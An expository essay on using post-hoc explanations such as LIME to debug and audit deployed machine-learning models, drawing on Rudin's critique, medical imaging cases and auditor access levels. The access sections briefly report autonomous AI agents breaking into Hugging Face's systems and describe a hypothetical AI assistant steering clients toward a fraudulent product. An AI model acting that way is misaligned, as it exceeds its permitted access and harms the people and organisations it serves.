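# Post-hoc explanation for debugging and auditing models already in deployment

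## Black boxes, explanations after the fact, and who has to inspect them

Post-hoc explanation applies a separate method to a trained machine-learning model to explain how it behaves. Developers use it to look for faults in their own models, and auditors use it to check models that belong to someone else. It is needed because many models in hospitals, courts and banks give predictions without reasons that a person could check. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that high-stakes decisions should instead be made with models people can understand directly.

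Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, describe a situation in which someone might use these methods. An engineer receives a trained neural network, a ResNet-50 (a standard design for recognising images), that a hospital will use to detect arthritis in knee X-rays. The network relies on a hospital tag that appears in the images. The engineer does not know this and has to find out from the finished network whether something is wrong with it.

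### Basic terms

Rudin uses "black box" to mean either a function too complicated for any person to comprehend or one that its owner keeps secret. The knee network is the first kind. The engineer can print out all of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and still not follow how they turn an image into a diagnosis. COMPAS is a proprietary tool that American courts use in bail and parole decisions to predict whether the police will arrest a person again. It is the second kind, however simple its formula. Disclosure would let outsiders inspect a secret formula, but it would do little to help them understand a network with millions of weights.

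People can read an inherently interpretable model directly. Rudin's example for the same task as COMPAS is a list of three rules. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. A defendant can work out the prediction by hand and see which fact produced it.

The engineer needs a post-hoc explanation of the knee network. One common type is a feature attribution, which scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to the prediction. An attribution that gave high scores to the tag and low scores to the joint would point her to the fault. In *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, a survey of methods for language models, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021) distinguish local explanations, which concern a single prediction, from global ones, which concern the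 whole model. The engineer wants to know what the network relies on, which is a global question, but much of what she can obtain explains only one X-ray at a time.

Fidelity is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes. It is easy to confuse with how often the explanation's predictions agree with the model's. Rudin points out that most models of re-arrest don't use race, but they do use age and criminal history, which correlate with race in the data. An explanation model that uses race could therefore reproduce many of the original model's predictions and still be wrong about how the original reached them.

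The tag is a spurious feature because it predicts the label in the data but has no meaningful connection to the task. Adebayo and colleagues note that only someone with expertise in the subject can ultimately judge what is spurious. A chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung, is a harder case than the tag because it has an obvious medical connection to the condition. But a model that detects the drain is useless for finding untreated patients.

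### Clever Hans and the held-out test

In the early 1900s a German schoolteacher, Wilhelm von Osten, exhibited a horse named Hans that tapped answers to arithmetic problems with his hoof. A commission of 13 people, including a veterinarian and a circus manager, looked for tricks and found none. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then brought in other questioners, varied whether they knew the answer, and used blinders to control what the horse could see. Hans answered 50 of 56 questions correctly when he could see the questioner and 2 of 35 when he could not. Hans was responding to a slight change in posture and expression that people made unintentionally as the taps reached the right number.

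Researchers call it Clever Hans behaviour when a model gives right answers by relying on a spurious feature. The commission would have learned nothing by asking the horse more questions, so long as the questioner knew the answer and stood in view. Developers usually test a machine-learning model by measuring its accuracy on data they set aside before training, and this test has the same weakness. It exposes overfitting, in which a model fits peculiarities of its training examples and does worse on new ones. But if the tag also accompanies arthritis in the set-aside images, a network that relies on the tag will do well on both those and the training images.

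Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, found this pattern in real chest X-rays. They trained a network on images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% of the images were labeled as pneumonia, and from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% were. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The network scored 0.931 on held-out images from the same two institutions, but 0.815 on images from Indiana. A rule that ranked patients by institution alone scored 0.861 on the same held-out images.

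A separate network correctly identified the source of more than 99.9% of the images from the two institutions, helped by a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. When Zech and colleagues scored the pneumonia network within each institution, where knowing the source no longer helps, the AUC fell to 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. The held-out data therefore contained evidence that the network relied on the source, but only someone who already thought of splitting the data by hospital would have found it.

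The Indiana result is weak evidence on its own, because that set had only 39 cases of pneumonia and the hospitals differed in many ways. Zech and colleagues also ran a more convincing controlled experiment, using training sets that differed only in how pneumonia was distributed between the two institutions. When the rates were equal, the network scored 0.739 in the ordinary test on held-out data and 0.732 in Indiana. When nearly all the pneumonia was at Mount Sinai, it scored much higher on held-out data (0.899) but lower in Indiana (0.641).

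Testing a model on data from a new hospital helps, but it is no guarantee. Doctors everywhere put drains in collapsed lungs, and Zech and colleagues warn that a model which exploits a common medical practice may do well at every site and still have little clinical use. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) trained networks on chest X-rays from which they had removed a rectangle containing the lungs. The networks still reached an AUC of at least 0.74 for pneumonia, a disease of the lungs. Some other conditions in the study can leave visible signs outside the lungs, so success on those is less suspicious. Knee X-rays carry stray information too. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* recounts how Hill and colleagues trained a network to predict from them, with moderate accuracy, which patients avoid refried beans.

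### Debugging and auditing

Debugging is the search for a fault in order to fix it, while auditing is the search for a fault in order to report it to someone else, such as a regulator, a customer or the public. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, define an audit as a systematic evaluation of a system, often against criteria set in advance. Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025), in *Access Denied*, also include the audit's purpose, accountability, in their definition.

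Auditing requires stronger evidence than debugging. If the engineer suspects the tag, she can cover it and see what happens, and she loses an afternoon if she is wrong. An auditor's findings have to hold up when someone disputes them. When the news organisation ProPublica reported racial bias in COMPAS, the company behind the tool and several academics disputed the analysis. Zaccour and colleagues attribute such disputes largely to the poor access that auditors get. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, similarly hold that findings from an investigation after an incident must withstand a challenge in court, before a regulator or in a contractual dispute. An explanation of doubtful fidelity can therefore help an engineer decide what to test, but an auditor takes a risk by relying on it.

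### Four kinds of inspector

The original developer is in the best position to inspect a deployed model because it has the model, the training data and the people who decided how to build it, and it can usually retrain the model.

A team that inherited or bought its model, like the engineer with the knee network, lacks the model's history. The model may also have faults that the team did not cause. *ShortKit-ML*, a paper on detecting spurious features in medical imaging, warns that such faults in a large pretrained model can pass into the many applications built on it. Buyers of a commercial service often do not receive the weights. Dehghantanha and Homayoun imagine a financial firm that buys an AI assistant, which then starts steering clients toward a fraudulent product. The firm can search its logs, its instructions to the assistant and the documents the assistant retrieved, but only the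 provider can check whether someone poisoned the training data.

An appointed auditor works under a contract or a legal mandate. New York City, for example, requires an annual independent bias audit of automated hiring tools (Cen and Alur). A legal mandate can give the auditor considerable access. According to *Addressing the Regulatory Gap* (Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues, 2024), a body that certifies a high-risk system under the European Union's AI Act can examine the training data and, on request, the trained model with its parameters.

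An uninvited outsider, such as a journalist, academic or campaign group, has no such claim and depends on public interfaces, leaks, documents or whatever data the company chooses to release. The company may also resist. Zaccour and colleagues report that the research group AlgorithmWatch abandoned an investigation of Instagram's algorithm under pressure from Meta.

Much of the literature instead classifies audits as first-party (by the developer), second-party (by a contractor) or third-party (by someone with no contract with the developer). Hartmann and colleagues use the labels this way. But *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "third-party" for independent auditors who have deep access to a company's non-public information and may well be paid by that company. The label alone is therefore not enough to tell whether the company welcomed the auditor.

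### Levels of access

The names for levels of access are not settled either. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses "black-box access" to mean that the auditor can send inputs to the system and observe the outputs. *Audit and Assurance of AI Algorithms* (2021) uses "black-box" for the level with no access to the model at all. It is clearer to list what the inspector has access to, and each item on that list allows different methods.

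| Access | What the inspector has | Methods it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded outputs only | Past inputs with the model's answers, or just totals for each group | Statistics of past decisions; with individual records, a mimic model (a second model that learns to reproduce the answers) |
| Queries | Answers to inputs of the inspector's choice | Intervention tests, which change a suspected feature and compare the answers; local surrogates, simple models of the black box's behaviour near one input |
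| Output scores | A probability or raw score with each answer | The same methods with finer measurement; feature attributions from the change in score when part of the input is hidden |
| Internals | Weights, gradients and activations | Relevance maps (attributions drawn as a heatmap over an image) from gradients; tests of whether a chosen concept affects the prediction |
| Training data | The examples and labels behind the model | Searches for spurious features in the data; with internals, a ranking of the training examples that most influenced a prediction |
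| The right to retrain | The means to train the model again or further | Comparison of versions with and without the suspected feature; checks on whether an explanation is stable across versions |

Gradients measure how much the output would change if an input value changed slightly, and activations are the intermediate values a network computes before giving its answer. Access to scores, rather than answers alone, often matters. Suppose covering the tag lowers the network's probability of arthritis from 0.95 to 0.60. The answer is "arthritis" both times, so an inspector who sees only answers would conclude that the tag made no difference.

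Some outsiders have less access than the first row describes. Hartmann and colleagues report that researchers who audited an algorithm of the Austrian employment service (AMS) had only documents, so they had to reconstruct the system from descriptions they could not verify.

Cen and Alur explain that levels of access to a trained model are nested. Anyone with the weights can compute the scores, and anyone with the scores can read off the answers. Training data don't fit into this order because the same data can produce many different models. An inspector with only the data can establish that a tag goes with arthritis, but not that the network uses it. The engineer has the reverse problem if she has the network but never sees the images it was trained on.

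An inspector's formal standing does not determine their level of access either. Hartmann and colleagues classify the audit of Rotterdam's welfare-fraud algorithm as a third-party audit, yet its auditors could control the model's parameters and knew its learning goal. After autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, three researchers carried out the only external investigation, working for six days at OpenAI's offices. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) report in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that the investigators had seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved.

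## The argument from models that cannot be replaced

Rudin's advice is for people who are still choosing a model. The engineer with the knee network arrived after someone else had chosen one, as most auditors do. Defenders of post-hoc explanation often cite people in this position.

### Rudin's objections

Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a second model that reproduces most of a black box's behaviour. She argues that it can never be completely faithful, because a model that computed exactly what the original computes would be the original, and nobody would need the black box any more. An explanation that agrees with the black box in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and a user who can't tell which cases those are has reason to doubt it in every case. An inspector also has two models to troubleshoot instead of one, since a strange result may come from either the black box or the explanation.

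Explanations can also leave out too much. Rudin shows that, for a photograph of a Siberian husky, the relevance map for the label "husky" looks essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute". Both maps show which parts of the picture matter to the network, but not what the network does with them.

The fidelity argument is strongest against explanations that stand in for the whole model. A narrower statement can be true without copying the model. "Covering the tag lowers the predicted probability of arthritis on most of these images" leaves out nearly everything about the knee network, but the engineer can check it, and it may be all she needs. Rudin would rather call many so-called explanations "summaries of predictions" or "trends", but for debugging, the name matters less than whether the statement is true.

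Her alternative requires interpretable models that are accurate enough. The three-rule list for predicting arrests comes from an algorithm named CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists). It looks for the list that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

where λ is the price of an extra rule. If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only when the rule cuts the error by at least one percentage point. On data from Broward County, Florida, Rudin reports that the list and COMPAS had similar rates of true and false positives and of true and false negatives. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors and an expensive licence. The list uses three factors and is free. The length of the COMPAS survey has its own cost, because if staff mistype 1% of the entries, more than half of the surveys will contain a mistake.

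One county and one kind of prediction are limited evidence, but Rudin has other cases. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained more by reading its models to find and correct problems in the data. She also gives a general reason to expect that accurate interpretable models exist. A finite dataset usually permits many different models of nearly equal accuracy, which she calls a Rashomon set, and a large, varied set probably includes a simple one. This is a conjecture, and it is most convincing for tables of meaningful facts such as age and prior offences. For images, she points to networks that compare parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures, and reports that they are about as accurate as the black boxes they were adapted from.

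Rudin proposes two rules for governments. The stronger would forbid a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker would make any organisation that introduces a black box report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task, so that others could judge whether the black box is worth having. She accepts that the stronger rule could discourage companies from doing useful work if governments applied it too broadly.

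### The reply

Lecture slides from Harvard University contain the reply in brief. Anyone who can build an interpretable model that is accurate enough should do so, but sometimes there is too little data to build one, and "all you have is a (proprietary) black box". Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. Models in use have faults that accuracy figures miss.
2. The inspector cannot replace the model.
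3. Finding such faults takes some account of what the model relies on.
4. Post-hoc methods supply that account well enough to be better than none.

On this argument, inspectors should use post-hoc methods on models already in use. It doesn't follow that a hospital or court was right to adopt a black box, so someone can accept the argument and still want interpretable models in every new system.

Rudin co-wrote *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026), which presents a similar combination of views. She and her colleagues prefer interpretable models where they are feasible, but add that many modern models, including large language models, have no known interpretable design, and that post-hoc methods are often the only tools for understanding them. They still criticize these methods harshly, and say that explanations rarely influence what people do in practice.

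### Faults that accuracy figures miss

The pneumonia network that learned to recognise hospitals is good evidence for the premise about hidden faults. Liu, Glocker and colleagues (2022) warn more generally in *The medical algorithmic audit* that medical AI tends to learn spurious features, and that people may miss the resulting errors unless they look for them.

Similar faults occur outside medicine. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang et al., 2019) reports interviews with staff at a company that reads drivers' facial expressions from video. Its detector for raised cheeks focused on the mouth instead, because people tend to raise their cheeks when they smile. Such a detector could do well on most test videos and still fail on a driver who raises her cheeks without smiling.

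Rudin agrees with this premise and uses it herself. During the 2018 California wildfires, Google displayed air-quality predictions from BreezoMeter's proprietary model. The model rated the air ideal for outdoor activities while people were finding ash on their cars. Rudin doubts that outsiders will ever learn why the model was wrong. Cases like this show that hidden faults exist, but not how common they are.

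### Why the inspector cannot replace the model

The simplest reason an auditor cannot replace a model is that someone else owns it. A journalist who examines COMPAS has no power to withdraw it, but the courts that use it do, so the obstacle is the journalist's lack of authority rather than the task itself. COMPAS is also unusual among black boxes because, as Rudin concludes from its documentation, people could read the model if the company disclosed it. If so, a disclosure law would do more good than any explanation method.

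A contract can also prevent a model from being replaced for a time. A bank that has licensed a model may have to keep it until the agreement ends, and may need to know before then whether the model is treating customers properly.

Cost is a weaker reason. Rudin admits that interpretable models take more computing and expertise to build, and that many organisations lack analysts who can build them. She answers that when the stakes are high, a flawed model costs more than an analyst's time. That is a good reply to a hospital that could pay for a new model, but it doesn't help an auditor with a fixed budget and a deadline, who has to examine the model the hospital already uses.

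An organisation may also say that no interpretable model is as good. Rudin is sceptical, because she has worked on many high-stakes applications and has not yet found one that needed a complete black box. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) adds that most people who use machine learning never try to build an interpretable model. The organisation may therefore simply not have looked for one, which Rudin's reporting rule would reveal. Her scepticism is harder to extend to large language models, because nobody has a short list of rules that can do the work of an AI assistant.

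Rudin attributes much of this to money. A company that charges for each prediction could lose its business to a free list of three rules, so it has good reason to keep its model secret. She thinks only policy can change this, and suggests paying the developer of an interpretable model a lump sum and then releasing the model to the public. Governments and buyers could therefore change some of the obstacles of ownership and contract, but inspectors still have to work under today's rules. Even the stronger of Rudin's proposed rules would leave black boxes in use where no interpretable model is as accurate, and someone would have to inspect them.

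A more awkward objection is that better inspection tools might keep replaceable black boxes in use for longer. In her 2023 slides from Duke University, Rudin warns that explaining a black box gives it unnecessary authority, and that replacing it is almost always better. A hospital could ask whether a product is safe, receive convincing heatmaps from the vendor, and never ask whether a simpler model would do. Bhatt and colleagues found that explainability sometimes became a mere checkbox, and one research scientist told them that managers had strongly promoted it.

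But inspection can also weaken a model's authority. A hospital that learns its knee network relies on a tag has a new reason to drop the network. A few interviews aren't enough to show which effect is larger. That probably depends a good deal on who commissions the inspection and whether they have to publish the findings. Auditors could reduce the risk by also reporting the accuracy of the best interpretable alternative, which is close to what Rudin wants organisations to do.

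### Whether finding faults takes an explanation

*The medical algorithmic audit*, by Liu and colleagues, recommends several tests that need no explanation method. The auditor can look for patterns in the model's mistakes (exploratory error analysis), compare its performance across different kinds of patient (subgroup testing), and search for inputs that make it fail (adversarial testing). An auditor can also find evidence of bias from outcomes alone. The paper lists the shortage of reliable explanation methods among the reasons why medical AI makes unpredictable errors.

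The premise is false if "some account of what the model relies on" means a feature attribution. If any test result counts as an account, the premise is true but doesn't support post-hoc methods in particular.

A more modest version of the argument is easier to defend. Zech and colleagues could compare results within each hospital because they already suspected that the hospital might be a problem. Error analysis works without such a suspicion, but it requires errors, and the knee network may make few of them as long as the tag predicts arthritis. A method that starts from what the network responds to could point her to the tag when the other tests don't. An auditor who is short of time should judge post-hoc methods by whether they find faults that error analysis and subgroup testing would miss.

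### Whether explanations are better than none

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) offers a way to make "better than none" precise, by treating debugging as a decision. A developer sees a set of new inputs, the model's predictions and some explanations of those predictions. She then chooses a repaired model, and her score is the share of the new cases that the repaired model gets right. In an auditing version, a researcher studies a language model trained on data with an unknown bias and has to name the bias. The value of the explanations is the improvement they make to the decision:

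value = average score with explanations − average score without them

A misleading relevance map can leave an engineer worse off than having no explanation, because it may lead her to investigate the wrong feature or persuade her that the network is sound. An ideal reasoner could never do worse with explanations, since she could always ignore them, but real people don't ignore them. Whether explanations are better than none therefore depends on the inspector as well as the method.

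The choice of test cases also matters. If the new knee X-rays come from the same hospital, with the same tags, a repaired network that ignores the tag may well score lower than the faulty one. The repair would raise the score only on images where the tag no longer predicts the answer.

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) cites a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that popular feature-attribution methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a network behaves. Methods designed for a specific task can do much better.

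Oh's paper is about scientists who study a trained model to learn about something in nature, such as a disease. Despite its title, it doesn't defend the use of explanations for auditing. An imperfect explanation of the model can still suggest a hypothesis, which the scientists can test by experiment. Oh assumes that the model is a good approximation of the phenomenon, and explicitly excludes proprietary systems. But an auditor often has to deal with a proprietary system, and she can't assume the model has learned the right thing, because that is what she is trying to find out. Suppose an explanation of the knee network highlighted narrowing in the joint when the network was relying on the tag. A scientist might still get a true and useful idea about arthritis from the explanation, but the engineer would have learned something false about her network.

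Interviews with practitioners give the premise some support. Bhatt and colleagues spoke to about fifty people at about thirty organisations. Roughly twenty were data scientists who did not yet use explanation tools, and most of them struggled to work out why their models performed badly. The other thirty or so described how their organisations used explanations. The main users were machine-learning engineers who checked models before release, and explanations seldom reached the people whom the models affected. *Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders* (2020), from a workshop with the non-profit Partnership on AI, describes the same pattern. This evidence is much less informative about outside auditors, because it comes mostly from developers looking at their own models, with all the access they want and no opponent to convince.

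The tools had limits even for developers. Engineers at the facial-expression company could use heatmaps to see why the model had wrongly detected a smile in one video, but found no useful way to combine the maps from 100 million frames. No one Bhatt and colleagues interviewed reported deploying a method that explains a model as a whole.

More recent studies find that people still use explanations for debugging and still doubt them. In *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 people in companies and universities who work with language models. Debugging was a common motive for using explanations, but more of them wanted to justify a model's outputs to users or clients. Eight mentioned SHAP, which uses a rule from game theory to divide the credit for a prediction among the input features, and seven mentioned LIME, which fits a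 local surrogate. Eleven of the 15 said the methods they used did not meet their needs.

Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Eighteen wanted to debug a model, while only three mentioned compliance with regulations. Twenty-six said the explanations helped moderately or significantly. Yet 15 did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and eight had either not tested whether it was faithful or had assumed it was. Moshkovitz and colleagues point out that people with good experiences may have been more willing to answer, and that some practitioners in earlier research were enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood. A person who can't check an explanation is poorly placed to judge whether it helped, so these reports are weak evidence. Experiments with planted faults provide better evidence because the experimenter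 knows what the inspector should find.

### Searching for faults and certifying that there are none

How good an explanation has to be depends on how the inspector uses it. When she is searching for faults, the explanation is only a lead, and if it is wrong, an intervention test will usually reveal the error.

Certifying a model from post-hoc explanations means inferring that it has no faults because none of its explanations look suspicious. The explanations give auditors no lead to investigate, so any fault the method missed goes into service with the model.

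Suppose that 20 of 100 models have a serious fault, and that a method flags 12 of them along with 8 of the 80 sound models. A flagged model then has a 60% chance of being faulty, up from 20% before the test, and further tests can weed out the false alarms. But 8 of the 80 unflagged models are also faulty, so an auditor who certified all 80 would be wrong about one in ten. The method is therefore very useful for finding faults, but nobody should use it to certify a medical device.

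Rudin's point about the explanation that is wrong 10% of the time therefore counts most heavily against certification. It also counts against searching for faults, since false leads use up time and every search has to end. An engineer who looks at fifty clean heatmaps and then moves on has in effect certified the model, even if she never writes that down. An auditor can instead report which faults she looked for and how, without declaring that the model has none.

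People do use explanations to approve models. In the study by Bhatt and colleagues, one company works with lenders, whose risk analysts review explanations before a model's launch to make sure it uses the same features a human would. Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* reports that some clinical practices use saliency maps (another name for relevance maps) for quality assurance when AI reads chest X-rays. The study it describes found that the maps were "not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions".

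A doctor who relies on an explanation to accept a prediction for a single patient is certifying on a small scale, usually with no way to test the model further. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam objected to this use of explanations in 2021. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) summarises their view that explanations can be useful in general but not for individual cases, because users often can't tell whether a particular explanation is sensible and fall back on intuition.

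Ghassemi had already defended the use of explanations in audits. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, she worried in a September 2020 talk that explanations would make doctors trust bad advice, but thought that auditors should use them to catch flaws and biases. She also cited an experiment in which people were less likely to notice obvious errors when a transparent model made them than when a black box did. That result is a difficulty for Rudin too, since it suggests that people can over-trust a model whose workings they can see. *Clinical deployment environments* similarly recommends explanations for troubleshooting by developers and checks by auditors, while accepting the criticism that explanations cannot yet settle whether a given recommendation is correct.

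Cinà and colleagues think that the objection to individual use applies mainly to images. If a heatmap highlights an area that looks to a doctor like a kidney, she still doesn't know whether the model recognised a kidney there. Entries in a health record, however, have a clear meaning, so a doctor who learns that a prediction depended mostly on body-mass index and glucose can consider whether that makes sense for her patient. Cinà and colleagues would still choose a simple, readable model whenever possible. But where a hospital uses a black box, they want doctors to report explanations that look wrong, so that an odd explanation for one patient can lead the developers to a fault that affects many.

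## LIME: explaining a prediction by varying the input

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) explains one prediction at a time. It hides different parts of the input, records how the model's output changes, and fits a simple linear model to the results. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced the method. LIME needs only query access, so an auditor can use it on someone else's model.

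### How LIME works

Suppose the engineer wants to know why the knee network predicts arthritis for a particular X-ray. LIME takes five steps:

1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognise. For an image these are patches of similar neighbouring pixels (superpixels), and for a text they are its words.
2. Make many copies of the input, each with a random selection of the parts hidden.
3. Send every copy to the model and record the output, such as the probability of arthritis.
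4. Give each copy a weight, so that copies closer to the original count for more.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the output from which parts are visible. The coefficient of each part is its feature attribution.

*What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) describes the usual settings for images. LIME makes 1,000 copies of the image and hides each patch with a probability of one half by filling it with its average colour. It then highlights the patches with the highest positive coefficients, usually five.

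In mathematical terms, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

where f is the black box, L measures how badly g matches f near the input, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues use a weighted squared loss, summed over the masked copies:

L(f, g, π) = Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here z is a masked copy as the black box receives it, and z′ is the same copy written as a list of ones and zeros, with a 1 for each visible part. The weight of a copy comes from an exponential kernel:

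π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

D is the distance between the copy and the original input x, and σ is the kernel width. The weight is 1 for an unmasked copy, 0.37 at a distance of σ, and 0.02 at 2σ.

The penalty Ω is zero if g uses at most K parts and infinite otherwise, which keeps the explanation short. An exact search for the best K parts would take too long, so Ribeiro and colleagues choose them with Lasso, a form of regression that pushes weak coefficients to zero. They then fit the coefficients of the chosen parts by least squares.

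### A worked example

Take a photograph with three patches: snow, the animal's head and its body. Each variable is 1 if the patch is visible and 0 if it is hidden. Model A computes the probability of "wolf" as 0.1 + 0.7 × snow + 0.1 × head. Model B computes it as 0.1 + 0.8 × snow × head, so it responds only when both patches are visible. Three patches allow eight masks:

| Snow | Head | Body | Model A | Model B |
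|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

If all eight masks have equal weight, the least-squares coefficient of a patch is the average output when the patch is visible minus the average when it is hidden. The fit recovers Model A exactly, with coefficients of 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.7 for snow, 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.1 for the head, and 0 for the body.

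For Model B, the average output is 0.5 when the snow is visible and 0.1 when it is hidden, so the snow gets a weight of 0.4. The same calculation gives the head 0.4 and the body 0. The explanation correctly identifies the two patches that matter, but it does not show that they raise the output only when both are visible. An engineer reading it would expect the probability to fall by 0.4 when she covered the snow, but it would actually fall by 0.8, from 0.9 to 0.1.

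She could have had some warning from R², the share of the variation in the outputs that the linear model reproduces. It is 1 for Model A and 0.67 for Model B. Ribeiro and colleagues accept that there may be no faithful linear explanation where the black box is strongly non-linear, and suggest showing users an estimate of the fit.

Garreau and Mardaoui prove a more general version of the second result. If a detector fires only when p patches are all visible, and the kernel is wide, LIME gives each patch about 1/2^(p−1) of the detector's effect. With two patches, each gets half, which is where the 0.4 comes from. If LIME's patches cut the hospital tag into four pieces, and the knee network needed all four, each piece would get only an eighth of the effect, and the engineer might easily overlook the tag.

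### Choosing which explanations to read

The engineer can't read an explanation for every X-ray, so Ribeiro and colleagues use submodular pick, a procedure that selects a small number, B, of explanations for a person to read.

The procedure first explains every input in a collection. For a collection of texts, it puts the results in a table W, in which W_ij is the absolute weight of word j in the explanation of text i. The importance of a word is

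I_j = √(Σ_i W_ij)

and the coverage of a set of explanations is the total importance of all the words that appear in at least one of them. Submodular pick takes the explanation with the greatest coverage, then the one that adds the most to it, and continues until it has B explanations.

Suppose two explanations both contain "Posting" and "Host", a third contains "Re" and "God", and all the weights are 1. "Posting" and "Host" each have an importance of √2, while "Re" and "God" each have an importance of 1. The procedure first picks one of the two explanations containing "Posting" and "Host". The other would add no new words, so the procedure picks the third explanation next.

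Finding the set of explanations with the best coverage is computationally hard, but this shortcut always reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of that coverage. This holds because coverage is submodular, meaning that an explanation adds less coverage when the set already contains more explanations.

A word's importance grows with the number of texts in which it matters, so the selection may never show an auditor a fault that affects very few texts. The procedure also has to explain every text in the collection before selecting any. With 1,000 texts and 1,000 copies of each, that takes a million queries, which is expensive on an interface that charges for each one.

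Ribeiro and colleagues left the procedure for images to future work. Unlike the word "Posting", which is the same feature in every text, patch 17 of one X-ray has nothing to do with patch 17 of another. The engineer would have to notice for herself that the highlighted patches on different X-rays all contained the tag.

### The newsgroups classifier

Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, using 20 Newsgroups, a collection of messages from online discussion groups. It classified 94.0% of the held-out posts correctly, but LIME's explanations gave high weights to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

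They then collected 819 web pages on each subject, where these cues would not help. The classifier's accuracy fell to 57.3%, not much better than guessing.

This fault occurred naturally in a dataset that many researchers had used. Some had published classifiers for the task without realising that these would not generalise. In an earlier study, people had looked at many of the mistakes made on this data and still missed the problem. The case is good evidence that a list of influential words can reveal something that accuracy figures and raw examples do not. The fault was also easy to recognise once LIME had listed the words, since anyone can see that "Posting" is not a religious term.

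To find out whether non-experts could use the explanations, Ribeiro and colleagues removed many of the misleading words by hand and trained a second classifier. It did worse than the original on held-out posts (88.6%) but better on the web pages (69.0%), so anyone who compared held-out scores would have picked the wrong one. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk instead compared explanations of both classifiers side by side for six posts, with up to six words in each explanation. They were good at choosing the better classifier, especially when LIME supplied the explanations and submodular pick chose the posts.

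A cruder method, which removes the most influential words until the prediction changes, also helped the workers choose correctly. Every group saw explanations, so the experiment can't show how well the workers would have done with the posts alone.

Other crowd workers tried to improve the original classifier by marking words for deletion. Ten people each looked at ten explanations, and the researchers retrained the classifier once for each person, without the words that person had marked. Five new people then inspected each of the ten classifiers, and after a third round there were 250 classifiers. Accuracy on the web pages improved, although the workers had never seen those pages and spent only about 11 minutes on each classifier over the three rounds. With submodular pick, the workers removed about 200 words on average.

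The improvement depended on retraining after every round. An auditor who is not allowed to retrain the model could produce the same list of suspicious words but could not improve the classifier.

Ribeiro and colleagues also ran a simulation in which they added ten meaningless features that predicted the label in the training and validation data but not in the test data. They trained pairs of models that looked equally accurate on the validation data, although one was at least five percentage points better on the test data. A simulated user picked the better model most reliably with LIME and submodular pick. But this user recognised every meaningless feature on sight, which is hard for a real inspector to do.

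### Huskies and wolves

In the best-known demonstration of LIME, its inventors, Ribeiro and colleagues, deliberately trained a flawed classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies. They hand-picked 20 training photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 more images, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of what the animal looked like.

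Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken at least one machine learning course saw ten predictions from a classifier that labeled images as wolves or huskies. Eight predictions were right. In the other two, the classifier called a husky on snow a wolf and a wolf without snow a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, then answered again after seeing the same images with LIME explanations.

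| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but the students' task was easier than the engineer's. Their ten images included the two mistakes that reveal the fault, and 12 students had mentioned the background before they saw any explanation. The engineer may have no such mistakes to look at. The study also had no comparison group that took a second look without explanations, so some of the change may have come from thinking about the images for longer.

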